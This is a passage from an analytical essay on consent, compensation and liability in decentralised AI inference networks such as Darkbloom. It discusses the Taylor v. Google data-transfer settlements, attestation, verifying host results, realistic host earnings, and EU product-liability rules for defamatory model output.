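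The appeals court disagreed in the Ninth Circuit's *Taylor v. Google* (2024). It applied a three-part test for property:

- **Precise definition.** A phone company can measure cellular data, limit it and assign it to one customer.
- **Exclusive control.** People buy and sell data, and can share theirs through a hotspot. The judges compared a customer's claim to data with the claim to water that someone gains by diverting and using it.
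- **A legitimate claim.** Customers have paid for the right to send a certain amount.

Google's transfers came out of the customer's allowance, so the customer could no longer use all the data they had bought. The judges treated that loss as damage in itself, measured by the value of the data. They rejected a second claim, that Google should pay for the data as a service it had received. That claim required users to have expected payment, and they could hardly have expected it for transfers they didn't know about.

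McCarthy, in *The Ninth Circuit’s Broad (and Wrong) Standards for Conversion*, makes three objections. First, courts disagree about whether intangible things can be converted. Second, a data allowance exists only because of a contract with a phone company, so it is a contractual right and no more property than the time lawyers sell by contract. Third, conversion is for serious interference, and Google's transfers were so small that almost nobody noticed them. The plaintiffs avoided having to show serious harm by treating each tiny amount of data as a separate piece of property that Google had taken completely.

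McCarthy also cites *Intel v. Hamidi*, in which California's Supreme Court ruled that electronic messages were not a trespass if they neither damaged nor impaired a computer. He argues that it would be odd if the same conduct could be conversion, which is the more serious wrong. The law professor Eric Goldman adds that anyone who sends data to a person with a capped plan uses up some of that person's allowance, so the conversion ruling could make every such sender a potential defendant.

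The comparison with a lawyer's time is weaker for customers with a fixed data allowance. A customer with 5 GB a month can see how much is left, as with money on a prepaid card, so a company that secretly uses some of it has taken something definite. This argument doesn't apply to customers with unlimited plans, who lose nothing they would have used. The ruling also has limited authority because it is an unpublished decision that does not bind other courts.

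In the California case, a jury found against Google on 1 July 2025 and awarded $314,626,932. The vote was 9 to 3 (Levine, 2026, *Jury Awards $314.6 Million Against Google*). A Google spokesperson told Insurance Journal that the data transfers keep phones secure and reliable, that they use less data than sending one photo, and that users consent to them through terms of use and settings. The complaint had called the transfers "mandatory and unavoidable burdens" (The Record, *California jury orders Google to pay $314 million over data transfers*) because users could not switch them off completely.

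Google planned to appeal but settled for $350 million, with payments of up to $100 a person. Toth (2026), in *Do you qualify for the $350 million Google settlement for California residents?*, says the settlement received final approval on 24 February 2026 and that people have until 5 December to choose a payment method. But Levine, in *Google $350M California Android Data Settlement*, still listed the case as awaiting final approval in late July.

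The federal case settled for $135 million, to be shared among more than 100 million people. DeMarchi gave final approval on 21 August 2026 (MLex, *Google wins final approval of $135m settlement of Android data litigation*, 2026). Several objectors have appealed, and nobody will be paid until the appeals end (Levine, *Google Android $135M Settlement*, 2026). Google denies wrongdoing in both cases.

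The expected federal payment is $1.01 to $1.48 a person, partly because the two sides disagreed so widely about what the data were worth. DeMarchi described the dispute in March in the *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The plaintiffs valued the data at its average price and hoped to win up to $2 billion, or $19.05 each. Google wanted to count only the extra value of the data it used, which would have cut the total by 71% to 93% and left each person about $1.30 to $5.50. The plaintiffs conceded that this extra value was "arguably zero". DeMarchi had seen no evidence that the transfers had slowed anyone's service or led to extra charges.

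### Is tapping "Accept" consent?

Both settlements also require Google to tell users about the transfers and ask them to agree. The federal *Settlement Agreement and Release* contains the wording. People setting up a new Android phone will see a section called "Use of cellular data". By tapping "Accept", they agree that the phone may contact Google's servers in the background, including over the cellular network. The listed purposes range from fixing problems and protecting Android to developing new products and supporting advertising. Users can control some of these communications, but others "cannot be turned off". Google must also try to grey out a switch that appeared to stop Google Play services, the software that makes the transfers, from using mobile data in the background. The plaintiffs said the switch had never stopped the transfers.

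DeMarchi valued these changes because they help people decide whether to keep using Android. The changes also improve on a switch that didn't work, and they would give Google a much stronger defence under *Calhoun*, since a reasonable user who read the screen would understand that the phone uses mobile data when idle.

But the screen gives the owner no practical way to refuse the transfers and keep a normal phone. Google's new help page explains how to disable Google Play services altogether but advises against it, and many apps depend on that software. The owner first sees the screen after buying the phone, so anyone who objects has to return the phone or live with one that works less well. Existing owners have even less choice, because they receive revised terms for the Google Play store and accept them by continuing to use it.

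A phone can't work without some background communication, and people can reasonably accept the data use that security updates require, as with browser patches. Advertising and new products don't need cellular data in the same way, and Google could let owners refuse these purposes or restrict them to Wi-Fi. Google instead asks for one tap to cover everything. That tap is good evidence that owners were notified but only weak evidence that they consented to each use, and it would probably fail the GDPR's test for consent.

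The listed purposes also include "automatically downloading and configuring software", which is broad enough to cover an AI model. An owner who accepts this has had some warning that the phone might download a large file, but has not agreed to run other people's jobs on it, because the whole passage is about a phone communicating with Google.

### Does conversion cover processor time and electricity?

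A host who discovered that a game had been running strangers' prompts might try the theory from *Taylor*. No court has applied it to borrowed processors, so the outcome would be uncertain, and the host's electricity and processor time raise different issues from those in *Taylor*.

Electricity fits the theory well because a meter measures it, the household pays for it by the unit, and nobody can use the same unit twice. DeMarchi even used it as the example of something a person can use up when rejecting the claim about cellular data. Electricity also largely avoids the dispute over value, because most households pay for every extra kilowatt-hour, while an extra megabyte on an unlimited data plan costs the customer nothing. The $49 a year in the worked example is more than twice the $19.05 that the *Taylor* plaintiffs hoped to win for a period that began in 2017. The host would still have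 to prove how much power the program used, because the meter covers the whole home. An expert could estimate this from the program's records and the computer's power draw.

Processor time is a harder case. It has a market price, since cloud companies rent it by the hour, and a processor busy with one job has less capacity for others. But the owner bought a chip rather than a fixed number of hours, and idle time can't be saved for later. A program that runs only while the owner sleeps takes no processor time they would have used. McCarthy's comparison with a lawyer's time is much stronger here. A court might value the lost hours at the cloud price or at zero, which would repeat the argument about cellular data in a more extreme form.

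The host could instead sue for trespass to the computer. Under *Hamidi*, they would have to show that the program damaged or impaired the machine. A task that slowed down games or wore out a battery might qualify, but one that ran at night without causing such problems probably wouldn't. A careful company could therefore use a great deal of processor time and owe little more than the cost of the power.

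Goldman's worry also applies to electricity, since every website uses some of its visitors' power to display a page. Courts could avoid absurd results by treating visitors as having agreed to the ordinary work of showing them what they asked for, which doesn't include mining currency or answering a stranger's prompt. The Japanese court compared Coinhive's effect with that of adverts, which is a sensible way to decide whether something is a crime. The comparison is less suited to deciding whether a company should repay visitors for the electricity, because they lose something even if the amount is small, and the company can easily avoid causing that loss by asking first.

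### Does payment or a free product make consent valid?

Companies that share users' resources often call this a fair exchange. People already accept adverts in return for free apps, and some would rather lend a little bandwidth. Such a deal is acceptable when both sides know the terms, as when a player understands that a free game will add $49 a year to the electricity bill and thinks the game is worth it.

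Receiving a benefit doesn't show that someone agreed to what they gave up for it. ESEA's players got the anti-cheating program they wanted, but they didn't know it was using their computers' power to mine Bitcoin. Consent can also be valid without payment, as it is for BOINC volunteers, who get only the satisfaction of helping.

The exchange is especially doubtful when a developer adds sharing to software people already have. If an extension was free before the update and stays free after it, its users get nothing new in return. With Mellowtel, the revenue goes to the developer and the company, although CyberInsider notes that some developers offer people money to install extensions that use it. Those people at least know they are supplying something of value. A developer who can't afford to keep an extension free could explain this to existing users and let them choose whether to share,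 pay or leave.

Even a clearly stated exchange can be a bad one. Suppose a game costs $20, or nothing if the player lets it run a 100-watt task every night. After about five months, the player's extra electricity will have cost more than the game. Calling the second option "free" hides this, and few people would do the calculation while installing a game. The software maker should state the likely yearly electricity cost next to the price, and could stop the task once the player has covered the $20. The same applies to hosts who join for money, as with Darkbloom, since a host paid $3 a month loses money if the work uses $4 worth of power.

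Some people will accept these offers because they badly need the money. Their consent can still be valid, since most people also work because they need money. Banning the offers would take away an option without giving them anything better. But their need makes hidden costs more serious, because the people most attracted by a small payment are also the least able to afford a higher bill.

Payment also can't make up for asking the wrong person for consent. A child can press "OK" on the family television, and a tenant can install a program that uses electricity the landlord pays for. In a shared flat, websites will associate the scraping with whoever's name is on the internet contract. Before strangers can use a TV or games console, the software maker should at least require the password of the adult who manages the device, as many app stores do for purchases. That adult may not pay for the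 power or the connection, so the software maker should also tell them to get agreement from whoever does.

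## Consent when the host cannot see the work

Some decentralised inference networks hide prompts from hosts to protect requesters' privacy, so hosts have to agree in advance to run work they will never see. Whether that can count as informed consent depends partly on how the network is built.

### Two ways to divide the work

In the simpler design, each host stores a whole model and answers whole prompts. The coordinator only has to find a free machine with the right model, but nobody can host a model that is too big for their machine's memory.

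The other design splits a large model among several hosts. A language model consists of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the layer before, transforms it and passes it on. *Petals* (2022) introduced a system in which volunteers each held some of the layers and sent the intermediate results to one another over the internet. One of its models, BLOOM, had 176 billion weights. At 8 bits each, these take up 176 GB, so holding them requires at least eight graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each.

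A split model is slow because it normally writes one token at a time, and each token has to pass through every host in order. If eight hosts each take 30 milliseconds to send on their results, the delays add up to 0.24 seconds per token, so a requester gets at most about four tokens a second however fast the graphics cards are. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Petals ran BLOOM at about one step a second. At one token per step, a 400-token answer would take nearly seven minutes. The paper's own system splits the model between two machines, the requester's device and a cloud server, and uses speculative decoding, in which the system guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together.

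When a model is split across hosts, the host of the first layers can still work out the prompt. The hosts receive numbers instead of text, but the weights are public and include a table that links words to numbers. The ethics statement in the Petals paper discusses giving the public access to models trained on unfiltered web pages, but not the volunteers who would be running strangers' prompts.

Darkbloom uses the simpler design, with a whole model on each Mac. *Minions* (Suchter, 2026) describes a related system that lets a team pool its idle Macs. Colleagues can agree on what the pool is for, but Darkbloom's hosts and requesters are strangers.

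### One request's path through Darkbloom

Eigen Labs, a company best known for blockchain software, launched Darkbloom in April 2026. A prompt typed into its website goes through five steps, which Darkbloom sets out in its documentation:

1. The requester's browser encrypts the prompt with the coordinator's public key. Anyone can lock a message with this key, but only the coordinator can unlock it.
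2. The coordinator decrypts the prompt in its memory, picks a Mac that has the right model, and sets aside some of the requester's money.
3. The coordinator encrypts the prompt again, this time with a key that belongs to the chosen Mac, and sends it there.
4. Darkbloom's program on the Mac decrypts the prompt, runs the model and sends back the answer in encrypted pieces.
5. The coordinator passes on the answer, charges the requester and credits the host.

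The prompt is readable in two places, the coordinator's memory and the program on the Mac. Eigen Labs runs the coordinator on a Google cloud machine whose processor encrypts the memory, which prevents Google from reading it. Eigen Labs says it records the account, the model and the number of tokens, but no text. Requesters still have to trust the coordinator's software, as Eigen Labs' *Project Darkbloom* acknowledges. But in a September copy of its sales page, Darkbloom told customers that the coordinator "routes traffic it cannot read", although the documentation shows that the coordinator can read prompts.

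Some prompts pass through another company before reaching Darkbloom. OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, lists 12 models on its *Darkbloom* page that its customers can use on Darkbloom's Macs. Darkbloom's privacy guarantees don't cover what a reseller does with a prompt.

### What attestation proves

Before sending a Mac any work, the coordinator checks which software the Mac is running. Apple first confirms that a key on the Mac belongs to Darkbloom's program. The program then uses that key to sign a fresh message for the coordinator, so nobody can pass the check by replaying an old one. If Eigen Labs has approved that version of the program, the coordinator lets the Mac work for a limited time before it must pass the check again.

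This method needs macOS 27, but it requires less of hosts than the earlier one. Previously, hosts had to enrol their Macs in the kind of remote management system that companies use for staff computers. Eigen Labs asked only for permission to read device and security information, but Darkbloom's *Terms of Service* (2026) still made hosts accept "the risks associated with granting administrative control".

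Requesters don't check the Mac themselves. Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, explains how one machine can verify another on a requester's behalf. The requester verifies the software on the first machine, that software sends nothing on until it has verified the second, and so on down the chain. Every later check depends on the first. Darkbloom's coordinator publishes the results of its checks but not Apple's original certificates, so requesters have to trust the coordinator's results.

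Everyone also has to trust Apple. When Apple announced a private AI service on its own servers, Trail of Bits warned in *PCC* (2024) that attestation would give users only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the keys that sign the attestations. Darkbloom is in a slightly better position because Apple does not run the network it vouches for.

Attestation shows which program is running, and that program keeps the host out. It makes macOS block debuggers, the tools programmers use to look inside running software. It also stops other programs from reading its memory and runs only if the Mac's main system protection is switched on. These measures would stop nearly all owners. But the model still runs under the Mac's operating system, so an undiscovered flaw in that system could expose the prompts. Physical access weakens the guarantee further, because a host can keep the machine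 at home indefinitely, without the guards and locked doors of a data centre.

Darkbloom has become more careful in describing its protections. In July, it told requesters that hosts could not read their prompts, and that the only remaining attack was to probe the memory chips physically. By November, it was telling hosts that its protections "do not make the Mac owner cryptographically unable to read" the program's memory. The November version is the accurate one. "Operator-blind" describes the design's goal, and a determined host might still defeat the protections.

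Under Darkbloom's terms, hosts also promise not to try to read the prompts. A host who keeps this promise learns nothing about them even if the protections fail, but a dishonest host might find a way to read them.

### Checking that hosts return honest results

Hosts have a motive to cheat. A host who is supposed to run a large model could run a small one instead, finish sooner and collect the same fee, and the requester might blame the poor answer on bad luck. Darkbloom states that attestation does not prove that a computation was correct, although it makes cheating harder because the host can't easily swap the approved program for another.

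The most obvious check is to send the same prompt to two hosts and compare the answers. This doubles the cost, which would wipe out Darkbloom's 50% discount, and it needs a third host to settle any disagreement. It also puts the prompt on another stranger's machine. Two honest hosts can still give different answers, because models usually choose words partly at random and different chips round numbers differently. The hosts would have to use the same random choices, and the network would have to tolerate small differences.

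Spot checks are cheaper because the network repeats only a small share of the work. If it checks a fraction $p$ of answers at random, a host who cheats $n$ times gets caught with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With 1% of answers checked, a host who cheats 100 times has a 63% chance of getting caught, and one who cheats 300 times has a 95% chance. Each check can take less computing time than the original work, because a model writes an answer token by token but can read a finished answer all at once and test whether its tokens were likely. In a test on an M4 Max Mac, published on oMLX's *gemma-4-26b-a4b-it* page, Google's Gemma 4 26B read 1,206 tokens a second and wrote 77.7. Spot checks deter cheats only if the penalty exceeds what they gained, for example because the coordinator withholds a month's pay.

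The strongest method is a cryptographic proof, a short piece of data showing that a particular model produced a particular answer. The requester can check it quickly without trusting the host, but for large models, producing the proof has usually taken far more computing power than producing the answer. Researchers are trying to reduce the computation required. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) presents a protocol meant to hide the prompt from the machine that runs the model and let the requester verify the result. If such protocols become practical, hosts will be unable to read prompts even with full control of their machines. That would be better for requesters, but hosts would have even less chance of finding out what they are helping with.

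### Can a private network have informed hosts?

Privacy for requesters seems to rule out informed consent by hosts:

1. Requesters' privacy requires that hosts cannot read prompts.
2. Informed consent requires knowing what one is taking part in.
3. So a private network cannot have informed hosts.

Some jobs, such as a medical question or a draft contract, need to be hidden from the host, but someone who wants a summary of a public report may not care who sees it. A network could charge less for jobs that don't need privacy and run them openly for hosts who want to see the work. Those hosts would still learn little about the hidden jobs, because anyone with something to hide would pay for privacy.

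The second premise could mean that a host must know what each prompt says, or that a host must know what kind of work they are joining. The conclusion follows only on the first reading, but people validly agree to things every day without knowing that level of detail.

Letter carriers agree to deliver sealed envelopes knowing that a few contain threats or frauds. A landlord lets a flat without knowing what the tenant will do in it, and would wrong the tenant by walking in to look. Volunteers for Tor, a network that hides who is visiting which website, pass on encrypted traffic they can't read. They know the network helps dissidents and also some criminals, and they have decided the service is worth providing.

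In all three cases, people consent to a class of activity, but they also have knowledge or control that a Darkbloom host may lack. Letter carriers have sent and received post all their lives, so they have a fair idea of what is in the bag. Landlords know who the tenant is, can write limits into the lease and can go to court if the tenant breaks them. Tor volunteers can limit their exposure by only passing traffic to other volunteers, rather than making the final connection to a website, which reveals their internet address to the site. Those who do make the final connection can refuse certain types of connection.

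Hosting also differs from all three in what the person contributes. A letter carrier delivers a threat that someone else wrote, whereas a host's machine may write the threat itself. This gives hosts a stronger reason to care about the content, and makes cloud computing a closer comparison. Cloud companies run customers' programs without reading them, and nobody thinks they have failed to consent. But these companies know who their customers are, and they employ people to handle complaints and close accounts. A host at home can do none of this and depends on the coordinator to do it.

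So the argument fails, but hosts still need to know the limits of the work, who enforces them and how often forbidden requests get through. Suppose a Mac handles 2,400 requests a month, and one in every 1,000 is a forbidden request that gets through. The chance that the Mac handles at least one is about 91%. A host who says "I agree, as long as nobody misuses it" has not agreed to the misuse that will very likely happen.

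### Limits that would make the consent meaningful

The coordinator could start by limiting which models run. Darkbloom hosts choose from an approved list, which grew from two models in late May to at least 12 by November. Hosts learn little about the work from the name of a general model, since the same model can write a birthday poem or a scam email. They learn much more when the model is narrow. Someone whose Mac only turns speech into text knows that it will never compose propaganda, though it might transcribe propaganda that someone else wrote. Hosts also agree to a much wider class of work if they install a model that refuses less, such as the "uncensored models" that Umbra, a similar network of Macs, advertises on its *Private inference* page.

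Darkbloom's terms also bar requesters from exploiting children, writing malware, setting up phishing sites and carrying out unauthorised surveillance, among other things. They bar medical diagnosis and legal or financial advice too, unless Eigen Labs approves them. People constantly ask chatbots about these matters, so a host who assumed that requesters follow the list would have a false picture of what their Mac does. The list also leaves out lawful work that hosts disagree about, such as gambling adverts.

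Rules mean little unless something enforces them, and encryption determines where that can happen. There are three places to screen a prompt:

| Where screening happens | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On the requester's device, before encryption | No one else sees the prompt | The requester controls the device and may be able to remove the filter |
| In the coordinator, between decrypting and re-encrypting | The requester can't remove the filter | Works only if the coordinator can read prompts |
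| In the locked program on the host's Mac | Still works if the coordinator can't read prompts | Uses some of the host's computing power |

Darkbloom's coordinator already decrypts every prompt. According to Darkbloom's documentation, it does this to route and bill requests. Eigen Labs could therefore screen prompts there without exposing the text to anyone new. Requesters might object to a filter, but they already trust the same software with their text.

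Screening on the Mac would do the most for hosts. The locked program could run a small classifier on each prompt and answer, and decline any job in a category the host had ruled out in advance. One host might refuse sexual content and another anything military, without either of them reading the prompts or answers. The coordinator would then send the declined job to another host. Classifiers make mistakes and clever wording can fool them, so hosts could not count on blocking every unwanted job. But they would have a real say in what their Macs run, as Tor volunteers do when they refuse certain connections.

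Hosts also need some idea of what gets through the filters. A coordinator could publish monthly totals showing roughly how many requests were for programming, translation or companionship, how many the filters refused, and how many complaints it upheld. A new host would then know what kinds of requests to expect, though not what any particular prompt said. The coordinator would have to count categories as prompts came in, because Darkbloom keeps no text to classify later.

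### Joining, and staying joined

Darkbloom could tell hosts more when they join. Owners install it by pasting a command into the Mac's Terminal, so hardly anyone will install it by accident. But Darkbloom notes that a first start "asks nothing". Unless the owner types an extra option, the Mac starts serving strangers at the same time as it makes a model available to its owner, and it continues after every restart.

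This default is a problem because Darkbloom also promotes its software to people who only want to run models for themselves. One of them could start the program in the usual way and become a host without meaning to. If they had not linked an account, they wouldn't receive the money for hosting. Asking users at the first start whether they want to host would prevent this. Darkbloom already asks before setting up a newer service, which lets customers run whole programs in sealed-off virtual computers on a host's Mac.

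The class of work can also change a lot, as it did on that newer service, Darkbloom. At its launch in April, it handled text, images and speech. By late May it offered only text, and by November a host could also run software tests and workspaces for AI agents. Permission to run a stranger's program is much broader than permission to answer a prompt, so Eigen Labs was right to make it a separate choice.

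Hosts have less choice about updates to the main program, which Darkbloom advertises as automatic. The coordinator sends work only to approved versions, so a host who stays on an old version can keep earning only while Eigen Labs still approves it. If an update brings a new kind of work, the coordinator should stop sending jobs to a Mac until its owner agrees to the change. Hosts can at least leave easily, because one command removes the program and they lose nothing else they depend on.

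### What hosts earn

Most people who host on Darkbloom presumably do it for money, so a misleading income estimate undermines their consent as much as a misleading description of the work would. *Darkbloom*, a promotional newsletter piece by eli5defi, calculated that a MacBook Pro with an M4 Max chip could bring in $286.58 a month by running Gemma 4 26B for 18 hours a day, using $2.43 of electricity.

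At the time, hosts received $0.20 per million output tokens for this model, a price also given in Darkbloom's *Understanding and withdrawing your earnings*. To earn $286.58 from output alone, the Mac would have to write 1,433 million tokens in 30 days:

$$\frac{1{,}433{,}000{,}000\ \text{tokens}}{30 \times 18 \times 3{,}600\ \text{seconds}} \approx 740\ \text{tokens a second}$$

OpenRouter listed the model at $0.15 in November, and at that price the Mac would need about 980 tokens a second. Hosts also earned $0.065 per million tokens for reading prompts, which a Mac does much faster than writing. Speeds that oMLX lists for an M4 Max with more memory give these monthly incomes at the earlier prices:

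| What the Mac does for 18 hours a day | Tokens a second | Income in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Writes one answer at a time | 77.7 | $30 |
| Writes eight answers at once | 200.8 | $78 |
| Reads prompts and writes nothing | 1,389 | $176 |

Even a Mac that could do the last two at full speed at once would earn only $254. Better software or reusing work on prompts that start with the same text might raise these figures. The electricity estimate also looks too low, since $2.43 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour implies that a laptop at full load draws an average of 30 watts.

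The bigger problem was a lack of customers. Christopher (2026), in *Eigen's Darkbloom Turns Idle Macs Into a Private AI Network*, reported in late May that the network had served just over 600 million tokens in the previous month, with 250 Macs online at its peak. If all 600 million had been output tokens at $0.20 per million, the hosts would have shared about $120. Darkbloom's calculator estimated that Christopher's Mac alone could make $280 to $600 a month, and even the low figure is more than twice that total. The network's top earner had made about $6 in 30 days, or around $3.50 after electricity.

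Eigen Labs has since improved both the pay and the estimate. By July it was offering a base reward for staying online, subject to a fixed overall budget. Darkbloom's *Earnings Calculator* put this reward at $16 a month for a Mac with 48 GB of memory, more than the top earner had made in May. In September, Darkbloom's *The compute grid powered by people* page estimated earnings of $204.89 a month for an M4 Max with 128 GB, running a different model at $0.75 per million output tokens. Earning that much requires at most about 176 tokens a second, which is plausible for a Mac answering several people at once, but it also requires customers for more than 14 hours a day. The page calls the figure "a projection, not a promise".

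In October, Darkbloom warned hosts to expect lower revenue because data centres had become much cheaper to run, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm that lets you rent out your idle Mac for AI inference*. The headline gave earnings of $1.23 a day. If that is for one Mac, it comes to about $37 a month, which should cover the electricity but is roughly an eighth of the newsletter's figure.

Eigen Labs could use data it already has to give new hosts a more honest picture of what they might earn. Darkbloom publishes a leaderboard of up to 200 top earners under pseudonyms. The sign-up page could show what the median host with the same type of Mac earned last month, next to the projection and the likely cost of electricity.

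## Who answers for an output computed on private hardware

A Mac that runs strangers' prompts may eventually produce something harmful, and its owner will want to know whether they are responsible for it. Suppose a man asks a language model about Anna Berg, an accountant he might hire. The model replies that she went to prison for stealing from a client. Berg is fictional, and in this example nobody has ever accused her of anything. The man posts the reply on a local forum, and she loses clients.

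A real case of this kind arose in 2023, when ChatGPT summarised a lawsuit for a journalist and falsely said that Mark Walters, an American radio presenter, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, and a court in Georgia ruled for the company in May 2025. The judge's reasons included that the journalist had not believed the summary and that OpenAI warned users about mistakes. Berg would have a better case on the first point, because the man believed the accusation and repeated it.

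Walters knew which company to sue because OpenAI had trained the model and ran the service. On private hardware, the model developer, software maker, coordinator, host and requester may be five different parties, and each can blame the others.

### What it means to answer for an output

People use "responsible" in several senses, and in Berg's case these apply to different parties. A party is causally responsible if the harm would not have happened without what it did. The host is causally responsible because the host's Mac generated the sentence, but so is the company that supplied the Mac's electricity. Causal responsibility therefore helps very little in deciding whom Berg should blame.

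Moral responsibility means deserving blame. It usually requires that a person could have acted differently and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. The man who posted the accusation without checking it meets both conditions.

Legal liability means a court can make someone pay compensation or accept a punishment. It often falls on whoever is to blame, but a company sometimes has to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if nobody there was careless.

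Someone can also have a duty to find out what happened and explain it to the person affected. A hospital owes a patient an explanation when an operation goes wrong, even if the surgeon made no mistake. Berg may want an explanation as much as money, because she needs to know whether the model will repeat the accusation to the next customer.

### Grounds for holding someone to account

Control over the system is the most obvious ground for responsibility, because whoever chooses the model and updates the program can change its output. Knowledge of how the system is used also matters. Someone who learns that a system invents criminal convictions and leaves it running is more to blame than someone who doesn't know. Ignorance is a poor excuse if the person arranged it, for instance by choosing a network because no one there asks questions.

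Benefit is a weaker ground for blame, since people can profit from something without doing wrong. It is a better ground for sharing the cost, because a company that earns money from a risky activity should not leave the victims to bear the losses. The last ground is the ability to prevent harm. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply.

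The table applies these grounds to a decentralised inference network that runs an open-weight model. The scores are rough judgements, from 0 (little or none) to 2 (a great deal).

| Party | Control over the system | Knowledge of the use | Benefit | Ability to prevent harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | 1: trained the model but can't change copies | 0: sees no prompts | 1: gains users and reputation | 1: only before release |
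| Software maker | 2: writes and updates the program | 1: knows the kinds of use | 1: gains a larger market for its program | 2: can build in a filter |
| Coordinator | 2: approves models and assigns work | 1: handles prompts but may keep no text | 1: builds a business | 2: can filter prompts or suspend a requester |
| Host | 1: picks from approved models | 0: can't read the work | 1: earns a little money | 0: can leave, but can't stop a particular output |
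| Requester | 1: writes the prompt but not the answer | 2: reads the answer | 2: gets the answer | 2: can check it before sharing it |

A host earns very little from any one answer. In September, Darkbloom charged requesters $0.165 per million output tokens for one model and passed all the revenue to hosts. At that price, a host earns a dollar for about 15,000 answers of 400 tokens each.

Adding up the rows would be misleading, because a large benefit can't offset a complete lack of knowledge in assigning blame. The scores also depend on how a party behaves. A host who deliberately chooses a model that refuses nothing has more control and a better idea of what it may produce. A company that fills several roles, as Google does with Chrome, should answer for all of them.

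### The same accusation in four arrangements

Suppose first that the man used a model installed with his browser. He is both owner and requester, and nobody else saw the accusation until he posted it. In many legal systems, a person who repeats a defamatory claim answers for it as if they had made it, so Berg's first complaint is against him. The software maker should answer for shipping a model that invents convictions, especially if it advertised the model as a way to look people up. It is also best placed to explain and correct the error. If the man had downloaded open weights and set up the program himself, he would have taken over much of the software maker's role.

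A phone keyboard trained with federated learning might harm someone named Berg by suggesting "thief" whenever a user types that name. The software maker should answer for the suggestion because it chose the training method, tested the model and released it. A user who sends the word without noticing has been careless, but the keyboard made that mistake easy.

In bundled compute sharing, a firm might rent the PCs of people who play a free game and use them to write profiles of every accountant in the region. The firm is primarily responsible for the profiles because it publishes them. The game's maker, which sold the computing capacity, shares the blame if it did not check what its customers were doing. The player has done nothing wrong. But if the firm also posts the profiles through the player's internet connection, an accountant's lawyer will find the player's address before the firm's,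 and the player will have to explain something they know nothing about. Because the game's maker put the player in that position, it should pay any legal costs and keep records that can clear the player.

In a decentralised inference network, a user who posts an output answers for what they posted. The coordinator answers for the service, because it approved the model, set the rules and chose the machine. The host answers only for their own misconduct, such as secretly substituting a cheaper model that makes more mistakes.

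### Do contributors share responsibility for a joint model?

Thousands of people helped to train the keyboard whose output calls Berg a thief. Each Gboard training round averages contributions from at least 6,500 equally weighted phones, so one phone supplies at most about 0.015% of the average. Its owner doesn't know what the others typed and can't test the finished model. Each owner plays only a tiny causal part, and it would be absurd to blame them.

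Contributors can deserve a say in how a company uses the joint model, as argued earlier, without deserving blame for harm it causes, even though their share is equally small in both cases. People can deserve a say in a project simply because it uses something of theirs, but they deserve blame only if they knew or should have known about the harm and could have done something about it. For example, a shareholder with one share may vote at the annual meeting but isn't to blame for a fraud that the directors concealed.

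A contributor can become responsible by acting differently. Someone who types "Anna Berg is a thief" hundreds of times to plant the phrase in the model is to blame, even if the attempt fails because the coordinator limits each phone's influence. Someone who learns that a project is building a harmful model and stays in it also bears a little responsibility. Consent matters too. The patient James, in the example by Hatherley and colleagues, never agreed to help train a model that scores attractiveness, so he is not responsible for it. If the hospital had asked and he had agreed, he could no longer say the model had nothing to do with him.

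Unlike four phone owners, four hospitals that train a model together each have a real share of the responsibility, because each knows the purpose, can check its own records and probably helps to decide whether the model is good enough to use. After an accident, they may be unable to work out how large each share is, because no hospital can inspect the others' data. They should agree before training starts on who will answer to an injured patient, and divide the costs among themselves afterwards.

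### Roles under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides most of its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, even if it charges nothing. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than a personal, non-professional activity.

In a decentralised inference network, the model developer is the provider of the model, and the coordinator is probably the provider of the system that requesters use. The man asking about his taxes is not a deployer because his use is personal, but he would be one if he were using the network to choose an accountant for his company.

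The host fits neither definition well. They did not develop the system, and they don't use it under their own authority, because the coordinator decides which model runs and which prompts it receives. Being paid means that hosting is not a purely personal activity, but that alone doesn't make the host a deployer.

These roles give Berg little direct help. The Act gives people a right to an explanation only for certain decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system, such as one that assesses credit. A chatbot's answer to a private question isn't such a decision. The Act also gives injured people no right to compensation, and in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

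### When the program counts as a defective product

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), aims to provide compensation without proof of carelessness. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product whether it runs on a phone or in a data centre, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A coordinator that offers its own AI service could therefore be a manufacturer even if it owns none of the machines the service runs on.

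The first of two obstacles Berg would face is that information is not a product. The directive's introductory recitals list e-books and media files as examples of content that the rules don't cover. A software maker could argue that a false sentence is also just information. Berg could reply that her complaint is about a program that invents convictions when it runs, and according to the recitals, software can cause damage "through its execution". Her argument is stronger, but the courts will have to decide.

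The second obstacle, which is worse for Berg, is that the directive compensates people only for death, personal injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that are not used for work. It doesn't cover harm to reputation, or lost business by itself. Berg could claim if the accusation caused a medically recognised psychological illness. She could perhaps also claim if someone who believed it smashed the windows of her home, because a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. She would still have to show that a defect in the program caused the damage. The directive is better suited to physical accidents, such as the release of poisonous gas when someone follows instructions from a model on their phone to mix two cleaning products.

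Its rules on updates matter for private devices. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software still under the "manufacturer's control", or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates, directly or through another company. A browser maker therefore can't avoid liability because the faulty model ran on somebody else's laptop.

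Ending software support usually doesn't free a maker from liability for a language model that invents convictions. The maker still answers for defects that existed at release, and such a model has usually had that fault from the start.

Software already on people's devices mostly stays under the old rules from 1985. An update can bring it under the new rules if the changes are so large that the result is in effect a new product. Adding a general-purpose model to an old browser might be enough if it creates a new kind of risk that the maker did not foresee in its original risk assessment.

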